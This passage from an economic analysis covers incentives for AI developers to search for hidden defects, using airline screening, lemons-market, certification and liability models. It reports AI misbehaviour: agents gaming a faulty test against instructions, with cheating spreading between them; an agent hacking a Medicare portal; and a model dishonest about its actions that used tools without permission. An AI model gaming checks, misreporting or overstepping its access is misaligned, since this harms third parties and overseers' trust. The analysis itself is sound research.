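A firm may also do less because others are doing too little. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, explain this with two airlines that must decide whether to screen the bags they check in. Screening costs an airline 185. Without it, there is a 20% chance that a bomb in one of its own bags destroys its plane, a loss of 1,000. There is also a 10% chance that a careless partner passes on a bag that destroys the plane, and the airline has no time to screen transferred bags. A second bomb does no further damage. The expected costs are:

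| | B screens | B does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **A screens** | A pays 185, B pays 185 | A pays 285, B pays 200 |
| **A does not screen** | A pays 200, B pays 285 | A pays 280, B pays 280 |

Screening costs each airline 185. It is worth 200 to airline A if airline B also screens, but only 180 if B doesn't, because 10% of the time B's bag would have destroyed the plane anyway. A therefore gains 15 by screening if B does and loses 5 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so either both airlines screen or neither does. If neither screens, each bears an expected cost of 280 instead of 185, but neither gains by being the first to change.

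In general, with *p* for the chance of a loss from the firm's own carelessness, *q* for the chance of one passed on by the other firm, *L* for the loss and *c* for the cost of care, both outcomes are stable when

pL(1 − q) < c < pL

Here that means any cost between 180 and 200. The situation is worse between 200 and 280, because neither airline will screen, regardless of what the other does, even though both would be better off if both screened.

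AI firms can be in the same position if they train models on each other's output or let their agents work on shared files. A firm that has searched its own model thoroughly can still take in a defect from a partner. The number of partners matters too. A suitcase can go to only one other airline, but an intruder in one computer can often reach the whole network. Kunreuther and Heal find that in the network case, the incentive to take care approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. For example, precautions worth 200 to a firm on its own would be worth only about 70 if it had ten careless partners, each with a 10% chance of infecting it.

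Once enough firms take care, it becomes worthwhile for the rest to do the same, so a rule or agreement that covers part of the industry may be enough to change the behaviour of the whole industry.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Bad behaviour can spread from one AI agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems. One of the tests for each problem was wrong, so correct code always failed it. An agent could pass by writing code to fool the test, but its instructions forbade this and required it to report any task it could not complete.

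Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

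A developer that tests this model in isolation will see a 7% cheating rate, but a customer whose agents share a workspace with badly behaved ones may see a much higher rate. The benefit of one firm's care can therefore depend on how careful other firms are, and *q* measures this dependence in the airline model.

Vaid observed agents, not firms, so the study does not show that firms spend less on detection when others are careless. It also did not test for backdoors. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The habit did not always last. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

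Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, which suggests a way out. If a developer can train a model to behave well even when others cheat, *q* is close to zero for that model, and other developers' carelessness is no reason to spend less. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier version of Claude copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

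### Who pays when an AI system fails

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website of Australia's public health insurance system, and opened both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The agent was working on a health research task (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). There is no sign that anyone planted this misconduct or that a trigger set it off, so a backdoor scanner might have found nothing.

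The breach is still useful evidence about who bears the losses. The Australian government appears to have been a third party, harmed by an agent doing somebody else's research. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent was not believed to have reached personal information "at this stage". The headline of Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) mentions three other government systems that the agent may have compromised. Somebody had to find out what the agent had reached, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra.

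OpenAI also suffered. Hollingworth reports that Albanese described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and complained to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how late it had disclosed the breach. A public rebuke from a head of government is bad for business, but this one came in September, three months after the breach, and a company's reputation can suffer only once people know what happened.

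The incident and the attacks on Yahoo show that outsiders can bear a substantial part of the losses, but one incident is not enough to establish how losses are usually divided between developers and everyone else.

### The developer's own stake

A developer could object that the example understates its losses. Customers who have been harmed may leave permanently, investors may lose confidence, and a reputation for dangerous products is hard to repair. On this view, the developer already has ample reason to search thoroughly for defects.

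The objection is stronger than it may seem, because detection has diminishing returns. If the total harm stays at $5,000 million but the developer bears a different amount of it, the results are:

| Developer's own loss ($m) | What it spends ($m) | Chance of finding the defect | Cost to society of the underinvestment ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 0% | 80.0 |
| 500 | 3.5 | 50% | 33.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 75% | 11.9 |
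| 2,500 | 11.5 | 90% | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 15.0 | 95% | 0 |

A developer that would lose half as much as society from a hidden defect will still do almost all the detection society would want. Competition can increase the developer's loss without adding to the total harm, because when customers leave for a rival, the revenue goes with them.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, accepts part of this argument. He writes that market forces, in addition to legal liability, already give firms a reason to take care over small risks and product accidents, which harm their own customers. He considers market forces too weak for catastrophic accidents that harm third parties. In the example, the market might then bring the developer up to $10.4 million, the level that takes account of its customers, but not to $15.0 million.

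Even the $10.4 million figure may be optimistic, because it depends on customers being able to tell how hard a developer has looked for defects. In the model in *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, firms underinvest in protecting themselves and their clients because the clients cannot observe the investment.

The damage to a firm's reputation may also be temporary. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* summarises studies of share prices after security failures. One found that a company's share price was more likely to fall if the breach had exposed confidential information. Another, on privacy breaches, pointed to a fall followed by an eventual recovery. These studies concern breaches that became public, but a hidden defect may do damage that nobody traces to the model. If people traced only half of such failures to the developer, and it lost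 nothing from the rest, its expected stake would fall from $500 million to $250 million, and it would then spend nothing on detection.

Trout lists other reasons why AI developers may take too little care. They are racing for market share, and the founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Safety research has large upfront costs, and rivals share in the benefits. A disaster at one company comparable to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would also damage the whole industry's reputation. The company that caused it would not pay for the harm to its competitors, so that harm is an externality.

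Some developers may be unable to pay the full damages they owe, which further limits their stake. At others, managers and staff may want to prevent harm to strangers even when it costs the company money, and none of these models includes that motive.

### How much is shown and how much is inferred

Gordon and Loeb prove that the optimal amount to spend rises with the potential loss, provided that returns diminish smoothly and spending something is worthwhile. A developer that bears only part of the harm, and considers only its own losses, will therefore spend too little on detection. This is true whatever the actual numbers are, unless the search is so expensive, or a defect so unlikely, that society would not want to pay for the search either.

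That real developers behave like this is an inference from the cases in which outsiders bore the losses, and from the experience of banks and universities with ordinary computer security. To test it directly, a researcher would need to know what developers spend on detection. A company's total safety budget would be a poor substitute, because it can include content filters, policy staff and research unrelated to finding hidden defects in a particular model. Detection spending may also be hard to separate from other testing costs, because the same engineers and computers may do both.

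The size of the gap is the least certain part. The $11.5 million in the example comes from invented numbers and should not appear in a cost-benefit analysis. A real estimate would benefit most from evidence on how much of the harm the developer bears. A developer that bears a tenth of it, as in the example, misses half of the existing defects, while one that bears half misses one in ten. In the second case, a costly new rule could easily do more harm than good.

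## Why buyers do not pay for better detection

In the example, $1,500 million of the harm from a missed defect falls on the developer's customers, so they have good reason to want a more thorough search than the developer would choose. If the developer spends $10.4 million on searching instead of $3.5 million, the customers' expected loss falls from $15 million to $3.75 million. Together they should be willing to pay up to $11.25 million more for the better-searched model, and the extra searching costs only $6.9 million. Both sides could gain, but only if the customers can tell a well-searched model from a badly searched one.

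### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed what can happen to a market when only the sellers know the quality of what they sell. Anderson illustrates the argument with 200 used cars: 100 good ones ("plums") worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each. Only the owners know which are which.

1. A buyer has an even chance of getting a plum or a lemon, so a car is worth $2,000 to him on average, and that is what he offers.
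2. The owner of a plum would be giving up a $3,000 car for $2,000, so she keeps it. The owners of lemons are happy to sell.
3. Buyers notice that only lemons are for sale and cut their offers to $1,000.
4. No plums are sold at all, although there are people who would have paid $3,000 for a car they knew to be good.

With these figures, a plum is worth no more to a buyer than to its owner, so even a few lemons would stop owners from selling plums. If the owners of plums would accept $2,500, they could still sell as long as at least three-quarters of the cars were plums.

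In the AI market, the plum is a model whose developer spent $10.4 million on detection, and the lemon is one whose developer spent $3.5 million. Both models perform equally well in everyday use, so buyers pay the same for both. The careful developer has spent $6.9 million more than its careless rival but reduced its own expected loss by only $3.75 million, which leaves it about $3.2 million worse off. It can stay in the market, unlike the owner of a plum, and search less next time. Moore and Anderson observe that security vendors in this position put their money into marketing instead of engineering.

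### Quality that stays hidden after the sale

Economists call a product a *credence good* if buyers may be unable to judge its quality even after using it. By contrast, someone who buys a defective car usually finds out within months. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) applies the idea of credence goods to language models sold as a service, and gives examples of companies in other industries that exploited what their customers could not check, such as carmakers that falsified emissions data.

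The thoroughness of a search for hidden defects is especially hard for customers to judge, even after years of use. In the example, a defect gets through in 1% of models if the developer spends $3.5 million on the search and in 0.1% if it spends $15.0 million. If a customer initially thinks the two amounts equally likely, years of use without trouble raise the probability that the developer spent the larger amount from 50% to only 50.2%. The customer would need about 240 trouble-free models from the same developer to be 90% sure, and more if some defects never show up.

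People learn slowly even when feedback is immediate. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had 330 people judge skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. In each of 30 rounds, participants could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones (lemons) 15%. Participants learned after every round whether the answer was correct. Those who had no other information still overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates hardly improved.

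A developer could show customers which search for defects it ran, but they still might not know whether it was the search the model needed. A car owner has the same difficulty with a mechanic who both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair. In theory, the owner only needs to be able to check which repair he got, because the mechanic can win his trust by making the same profit on cheap and expensive repairs. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) tested such a market with language models as both the experts and the customers. The experts mostly set prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable, and no customer ever hired one. In earlier experiments with people, these markets often failed too. A developer that charges the same for a shallow search as for a deep one gives its customers similar grounds for suspicion.

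### Hiding a defect and never looking for one

A developer may know less about its model than the seller of a lemon knows about the car. Anderson and Moore consider this situation worse than a lemons market, and it needs a different remedy.

A developer can truthfully say "we know of no hidden defects in this model" whether it searched thoroughly and found nothing or never searched at all. It would be lying only if it knew of a defect, such as a backdoor it had found. A law against false statements therefore deters developers from concealing defects, provided that somebody can prove what they knew, but gives them no reason to search.

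Competition can sometimes reveal which sellers are hiding defects, even when no law requires disclosure. Erlei and colleagues describe the argument, which economists call unraveling. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best one will do so. Buyers then think less of those who stay silent, so the next best seller also discloses, and this continues until only the worst have a reason to stay silent. In practice, sellers often publish flattering results, withhold the others or make the product hard to compare. Proving that a model has no hidden defects also costs money and is sometimes impossible.

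A developer that has not looked for hidden defects has nothing to disclose, and a duty to report known defects may even discourage it from looking. The remedy therefore has to require developers to search or make it worth their while. But a developer always knows how hard it looked, so buyers can ask which methods it used, on which version of the model, for how long, and how often those methods miss a planted defect. These questions are useful whether the developer is hiding something or has never checked.

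### How vendors came to pay for their own evaluation

The usual remedy for a lemons market is certification, in which an expert inspects the product on behalf of buyers who can't. In the 1980s the National Security Agency did this at public expense for the American government's computer purchases, under a standard known as the Orange Book. Anderson considers it a virtue that the government both performed the evaluations and relied on them. But Anderson and Moore report that the evaluators were so cautious that products were often out of date by the time they passed.

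A European scheme, ITSEC, made the vendor pay instead, and the Common Criteria, the international successor to both, kept that rule. The vendor also chooses the laboratory, so it can look for the least demanding one. Governments try to prevent this by licensing the laboratories and issuing the final certificates themselves. When Murdoch, Bond and Anderson wrote *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012), they knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, while strict laboratories complained of losing business. Milder pressure may have kept the laboratories in line, so the lack of revocations does not prove that supervision was lax. But Anderson had worked on about six disputed cases by 2001, and the scheme had not proved satisfactory in any of them.

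Murdoch and colleagues investigated a card-payment terminal advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A criminal could record customers' card details and PINs by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire. A rear compartment had room for the recording device. A licensed laboratory, which the researchers could not identify, had evaluated the terminal, but the government body responsible for certificates had never been involved. A shop buying the terminal would have had to know that "evaluated" did not mean "certified".

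A genuine certificate can also cover the wrong thing. An IBM device that protected banks' encryption keys had layers of mesh and sensors to detect tampering, and it held the highest rating under an American standard. But the evaluation left out the software that controlled how keys could leave the device, and an attacker could exploit that software to extract the keys. Similarly, a certificate for a language model would not cover a version fine-tuned by an app's maker, or the version the developer releases next month.

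Certification can even leave the customer worse off. Anderson warns that a court may be less willing to order the release of technical documents about a certified product. A clinic disputing who was to blame for a wrong dose might then find it harder to get evidence.

### The seal that marked the worse websites

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites could display to reassure visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without the seal, and did the same for a stricter competitor, BBBOnLine:

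| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. It entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed downloads on isolated virtual computers to look for spyware. Edelman discloses that he sat on the company's advisory board.

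A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's sample, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so the seal should have made visitors more wary. The difference remained when he accounted for a site's popularity and type, and it shrank but did not disappear when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

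TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. It charged up to $7,999 a year and earned no fee from a site it turned down. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

In reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed and that all the others had to make changes before they got the seal. It could also have objected that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's rules did not forbid, such as hundreds of emails a week, but this would not have reassured visitors who took the seal as a sign of general good conduct. TRUSTe's claim to be rigorous looked weaker after the American consumer protection agency accused it of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual checks between 2006 and 2013 (FTC, 2015). TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and described the problems as isolated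 (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014).

Edelman suggests that visitors are slow to learn to ignore a worthless seal, so the good reputation of its first members keeps it valuable to later ones, and websites keep paying for it. Judged by their later conduct, none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. A seal for AI models could likewise gain a good reputation by starting with the most careful developers, then keep it after less trustworthy ones join.

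The BBBOnLine result is encouraging but weak. Three bad sites are too few to show that the stricter seal worked. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate showed the opposite effect, and neither estimate was statistically significant. The scheme had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 certificates and then closed to new applicants.

Restaurant hygiene grades have worked better. Erlei and colleagues cite evidence that displaying them improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. A dirty restaurant can't choose a more lenient public inspector, so how well similar grades would work for AI models depends heavily on who pays and assigns the testers.

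### What buyers of AI can go on

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as publishers of *system cards*, reports in which a developer describes how its own system works, how it tested the system and what risks it found. Google publishes similar model cards. These reports can be detailed, but the developer decides what goes into them, and a customer who can't inspect the weights can do little to check the developer's claims about hidden defects.

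Public benchmarks make models easier to compare, but their scores may not apply to the buyer's use. *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (2026) tested six models on material from Nigerian financial services. Mistral Small, which had a good reputation for safety, produced harmful output in 99.4% of cases before the researchers applied a remedy. GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 81.8% of legitimate bank messages. Well-known safety benchmarks contain no such messages, so a buyer could not have learned of this problem from them. The whole evaluation cost less than $2.50, which even a small company could afford. However, this kind of test finds only failures that appear in ordinary use, so it would miss a hidden defect.

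Large buyers also send questionnaires. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a 23-question form that American state and local governments send to AI vendors. Of 39 completed forms, 21 gave no performance results. Most of those 21 named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. None of the reported results came from a public dataset that buyers could use to compare products. Many vendors used the form to advertise, with promises to "revolutionize government operations".

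Some vendors had better reasons for saying little. In interviews, they worried that competitors could get their answers through public-records laws. Vendors that had built a product on another company's model often did not know what was in that model. The governments therefore relied on certificates such as SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data. Such an audit covers the company's controls but not the model's behaviour, so a company can pass it and still sell a model with a backdoor.

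### Whether information changes what people choose

Erlei and colleagues showed some participants a label with each AI system's test accuracy. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the lemons. When three of the ten systems were lemons, the label helped people get about 1.2 more answers right out of ten. With six lemons the gain was 0.8, and with nine there was no reliable gain. This is partly because an imperfect label is less informative when lemons are more common, which is when buyers most need it. With three lemons, seven of the eight high-scoring systems were good, but with nine, only one in four was.

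The label changed which system people chose, but not how often they used one. Even participants with complete information, who could always pick a system that was right 90% of the time, handed over only 57.7% of their decisions to it. The experiment had fixed prices and no real sellers, so it could not test whether a better product would have earned more.

Large business customers may be more demanding than people in an online experiment. When Futurum Group asked 876 decision-makers how they choose AI vendors, 51% named data handling and privacy controls, and 45% named price. *CIOs evaluating enterprise AI platforms*, a blog post by the software vendor Simpplr, describes a digital bank that dropped a supplier because it would not guarantee to keep the bank's data out of its training. A large consumer finance company scored products on ten criteria and put security first. In *AI Vendor Race*,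 Lee (2026) advises technology firms that safeguards can help them close sales faster, although their chief executives rank AI security and risk lowest among their urgent priorities.

Anthropic is known for its emphasis on safety and has done well with businesses, but those customers may have chosen its models for their performance rather than their safety. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the venture capital firm a16z, found that 44% of large companies use Anthropic's models in production and that its share has grown faster than any rival's since May 2025.

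The evidence that large customers care about safety is fairly convincing, but it mostly concerns things they can check before signing. The bank could read the clause about its data. None of these surveys asked whether customers would pay more for a deeper search for hidden defects. Some buyers don't ask technical questions at all. One public official told Kuehnert and colleagues that what mattered was whether the product solved the problem, not how it was programmed. Managers may also be protecting their careers. Anderson notes that they often buy products they know to be inferior from big-name suppliers because nobody will blame them if something goes wrong.

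A very large customer could insist on more, such as the right to have its own experts test the weights or a contract that makes the developer pay for harm.

### What visible detection would achieve

If buyers in the example could see how well the developer had searched for defects, and paid accordingly, the developer would lose a dollar of revenue for every dollar of expected harm to customers. It would then act as if it bore $2,000 million of the loss, and would spend $10.4 million on searching. Society would gain a net $30.6 million, compared with $33.5 million at the ideal level of spending.

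Imperfect information can still help. If customers paid only half of what a better search was worth to them, the developer would still spend $8.0 million and find the defect 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% if they paid the full value. But the extra payment has to depend on the search. If customers paid $11 million more for any model with a seal, and a developer could get the seal for $1 million without searching further, it would buy the seal and keep spending $3.5 million on detection.

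Nobody pays to protect third parties, but the same search also cuts their expected loss from $30 million to $7.5 million. They would gain much less if customers bore only $200 million of the same total harm and third parties bore the other $4,300 million. Fully informed customers would then induce the developer to spend just $5.1 million, and it would miss the defect more than a third of the time. Better information for the clinic protects the patient only to the extent that the clinic expects to pay for the patient's injuries.

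## What a finding costs the developer

In the example so far, a developer that finds a defect repairs it for free and releases the model on schedule. Real repairs take time, and the delay can cost far more than the search.

### Why early release pays

Anderson names three features of information technology markets that favour whoever arrives first. Many products, such as telephones and credit cards, become more useful to each customer as more people use them (a *network effect*). The first copy of a program may cost millions, while further copies cost almost nothing. Customers who have built their work around one product tend to stay because of the *switching costs*. Such markets often end up with one dominant firm, which gives an early release a large *first-mover advantage*. A company that says "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is therefore behaving rationally. Tight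 security can also hurt a product at launch, because it makes work harder for the outside programmers whose applications attract customers.

AI developers do have high upfront costs. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue. The other two features look weaker. A clinic gains little when another clinic chooses the same language model, except that popular models attract more compatible software. A person can try a rival chatbot in minutes, although the maker of the clinic's app would have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing to switch models. Anthropic's rapid gains among large companies suggest that many customers do switch, or at least use several suppliers. A developer that releases a model a month late can probably still win customers, so the comparison with Windows overstates the risk of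 a delay.

Developers may still fear falling behind. Trout points out that the heads of the leading companies say the race to build human-level AI will decide the future of humanity, and that they act accordingly whether or not they are right. Investors in a start-up that is losing money may also lose patience long before a rare defect does any harm. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities or running them only after release, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey covers opinions about research in general, so it doesn't show how much any company spends on detection.

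Waiting until version 3 is also a poor plan for a hidden defect, since users of the first two versions may never notice it.

### What a delay does to the example

Suppose that repairing the defect delays the release and costs the developer $300 million. Missing the defect would cost it $500 million, so finding it is worth only $200 million. That is below the $250 million at which searching starts to pay, so the developer's best spending on detection falls from $3.5 million to zero. Society would still gain $4,700 million from finding the defect, and the best spending for society would be $14.7 million.

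| Cost of the delay ($m) | Developer's gain from finding the defect ($m) | What the developer spends ($m) | Chance of finding the defect | Best spending for society ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 3.5 | 50% | 15.0 |
| 100 | 400 | 2.4 | 38% | 14.9 |
| 200 | 300 | 0.9 | 17% | 14.8 |
| 300 | 200 | 0 | 0% | 14.7 |

The last column counts the whole delay as a loss to society. If customers buy from a rival during the delay, the rival gains much of what the developer loses, and the best level of spending for society stays closer to $15.0 million.

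If an outsider gave the developer in the bottom row proof of the defect, the developer would hold the model back, because a $300 million delay costs less than a $500 million failure. But it would not pay to search for the defect. A developer can therefore have no reason to look for defects even if it would act responsibly on any it learned about.

Time spent searching is a separate cost, which the developer bears even when the model is clean. Even if repairs are free and instant, the best search saves the developer only $1.5 million on average, so the developer will skip it if the wait costs more than that. If the search wrongly flags 5% of clean models, it also stops being worthwhile once each false alarm costs about $31 million in delay.

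A larger stake makes the developer much less sensitive to delay. If customers could see how well it had searched and paid accordingly, the $300 million delay would cut its spending only from $10.4 million to $9.6 million.

### Methods that rivals can copy

A developer that invents a better detection method pays for the research, and its rivals can then use the result. Setting the delay aside, suppose ten developers each have a model like the one in the example. Any one of them could spend $10 million to invent a method that makes searching half as hard. The method would save each developer $2.5 million in searching costs and expected losses. Together they would save $25 million, and the expected harm to everyone would fall by $250 million. But no developer will pay $10 million to save $2.5 million, so each waits for another to do it.

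Economists call such a benefit to others a *spillover*. Trout expects spillovers to be large in AI safety because the product is mostly ideas, which spread more easily than machines. Companies must also pay for the research upfront, and a company with many competitors has fewer sales over which to recover the cost. Companies have repeatedly refined one established technique, the training in which people's ratings teach a model how to respond, and that work improves their own products. Trout thinks they do too little exploration of new techniques, which may include some of the work on reading a model's internals. This is an inference from the nature of the research, and there is some evidence against it, since Microsoft published its backdoor scanner and Anthropic helped run the public study of sandbagging.

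Making developers pay for all the harm they cause would not solve the problem. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) argues that AI law should centre on liability, but accepts that liability is a poor way to get companies to produce knowledge that everyone can use. Using an idea doesn't use it up, and it is hard for a firm to use one without revealing it to others. In the example, a developer that bore the full $5,000 million would save $8.3 million from the new method. That is over three times as much as before but less than the method's $10 million cost, even though the ten developers together would save $83 million. Liability gives developers a strong reason to use a good method once it exists, but inventing one may take something else, such as a prize or public funding.

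### A shared reputation

Customers often know more about an industry's reputation than about any one company's product, so a careless AI developer can benefit from the industry's good reputation. Trout warns that such a developer could also ruin that reputation for everyone. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, for example, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years.

Suppose a missed defect would also cost the developer's rivals $2 billion in lost business. The developer ignores this loss and still spends $3.5 million. If it took the loss into account, it would spend $11.5 million. The additional $8 million would save the rivals $16 million in expected losses, so they have good reason to press the developer to spend more, or even to help pay.

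American nuclear operators did something like this after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, issues report cards and relies mainly on peer pressure. It once got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout considers the institute unusually effective at self-regulation, but thinks it depends on the regulator's power to revoke licences and on a constant threat of stricter rules. He thinks the AI companies' equivalent body, the Frontier Model Forum, is still very far from being able to play the same role.

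A shared reputation can also encourage silence. When the owner of the Three Mile Island plants sued the manufacturer, embarrassing facts about both companies began to come out. Other nuclear operators pressed them to settle, and they did. AI companies that depend on one another's reputations would have a similar reason to keep a rival's hidden defect out of the news.

### When the law discourages looking

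What a developer learns about its own model may later be used as evidence against the developer in court. Searching for defects also creates some legal risks even if it finds none. In *ICLE Comments to NIST Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the International Center for Law & Economics argues that unclear privacy and communications law makes firms spend too little on recording what their AI agents do and checking those records for unusual behaviour.

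The center gives the example of a hospital whose agent helps process insurance claims. To detect that someone has hijacked the agent with hidden instructions, the hospital needs a log of the agent's actions and reasoning. But the log may contain patients' health information, and American law limits the hospital's use of that information to what is necessary. If a software company's agent works for many customers, each customer's contract may set its own deadline for deleting the same log.

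Firms can get into trouble for having too few safeguards or for keeping too much data. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards. It also ordered the alcohol delivery company Drizly to delete data it no longer needed. The center expects firms to err on the side of recording too little, because the losses from that are spread out and hard to trace, while an excessive log gives a plaintiff something definite to sue over. Large companies can afford the lawyers, so monitoring is likely to be weakest at small deployers such as the clinic.

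This explanation competes with the one based on externalities and calls for a different remedy. If a firm searches too little because others bear the harm, it should bear more of that harm. But the threat of larger damages would leave a firm that is afraid to look just as unsure of what it may record. The center therefore wants the standards agency NIST to define which records security requires and to publish guidance for difficult sectors such as health care. In the example, if every dollar of searching required another dollar of legal work, the developer would stop searching, although society would still want $11.5 million spent on the search itself.

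The argument applies much better to monitoring a product in use than to inspecting a model before release. Scanning a model's weights involves no patient records, so privacy law cannot explain why a developer would neglect it. The center also gives no measurement of how much monitoring firms have given up. It cites the Gordon-Loeb ceiling of 37% to suggest that even modest legal uncertainty can eliminate much useful monitoring, but the ceiling limits how much is worth spending and does not show how sharply spending falls when costs rise. The center's own comparison of countries is another reason for caution, because gaps in monitoring can persist in Singapore even after organisations formally adopt the technical standards the country relies on.

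A regulator could test the two explanations by clarifying the rules for one sector, such as hospitals, and leaving liability unchanged. If hospitals then kept better logs and other firms did not, legal uncertainty was probably part of the problem. Some of the restrictions are justified regardless. The center accepts that privacy rules rightly prevent mass surveillance and that monitoring systems can leak private information.

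### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI gave up the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding a problem with the model. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it would continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before.

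This is real evidence against the idea that AI companies will release anything to stay ahead. It is much weaker evidence that market incentives are sufficient, because the developer in the example would also have held its model back, even though it spent nothing on looking for defects. OpenAI's decision shows that it preferred a delay to releasing a model with known faults, but not how much it spends on finding faults it doesn't know about. Astra's faults also turned up in the company's own alignment tests, so they were not hidden defects in the sense used here. They were also the kind that annoy paying customers, so the developer had a good commercial reason to fix them.

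The delay may also have cost OpenAI fairly little. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two further models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. OpenAI also faced pressure from outside the market. It had recently disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement.

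Stronger evidence would be a developer paying for an unusually deep search, finding a defect that threatened only third parties, and delaying a model it badly needed to sell.

### Slowing down together

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together while safety measures caught up. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. In theory, any of these companies could slow down alone at any time (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). But they are competing to build the most powerful models. Anthropic and OpenAI have also been preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI has postponed this while it works on safety. In July, senior employees of several companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

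If market incentives were enough, a company would not need its rivals to slow down with it. AI companies are in a similar position to the two airlines that would both be better off screening bags but will not start alone. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, and the Trump administration described it as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. If these sceptics are right, the companies' calls for a joint slowdown are little evidence of how much they care about safety, and the calls still don't show that competition rewards it. A slowdown would only allow time for detection, and somebody would still have to pay for the detection work.

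The calls quickly led to a lawsuit. On 18 September four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that rivals who agree to progress more slowly than they would if they competed are giving customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs object to private agreements among competitors, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation. They treat Amodei's essay and the public replies as the main part of such an agreement.

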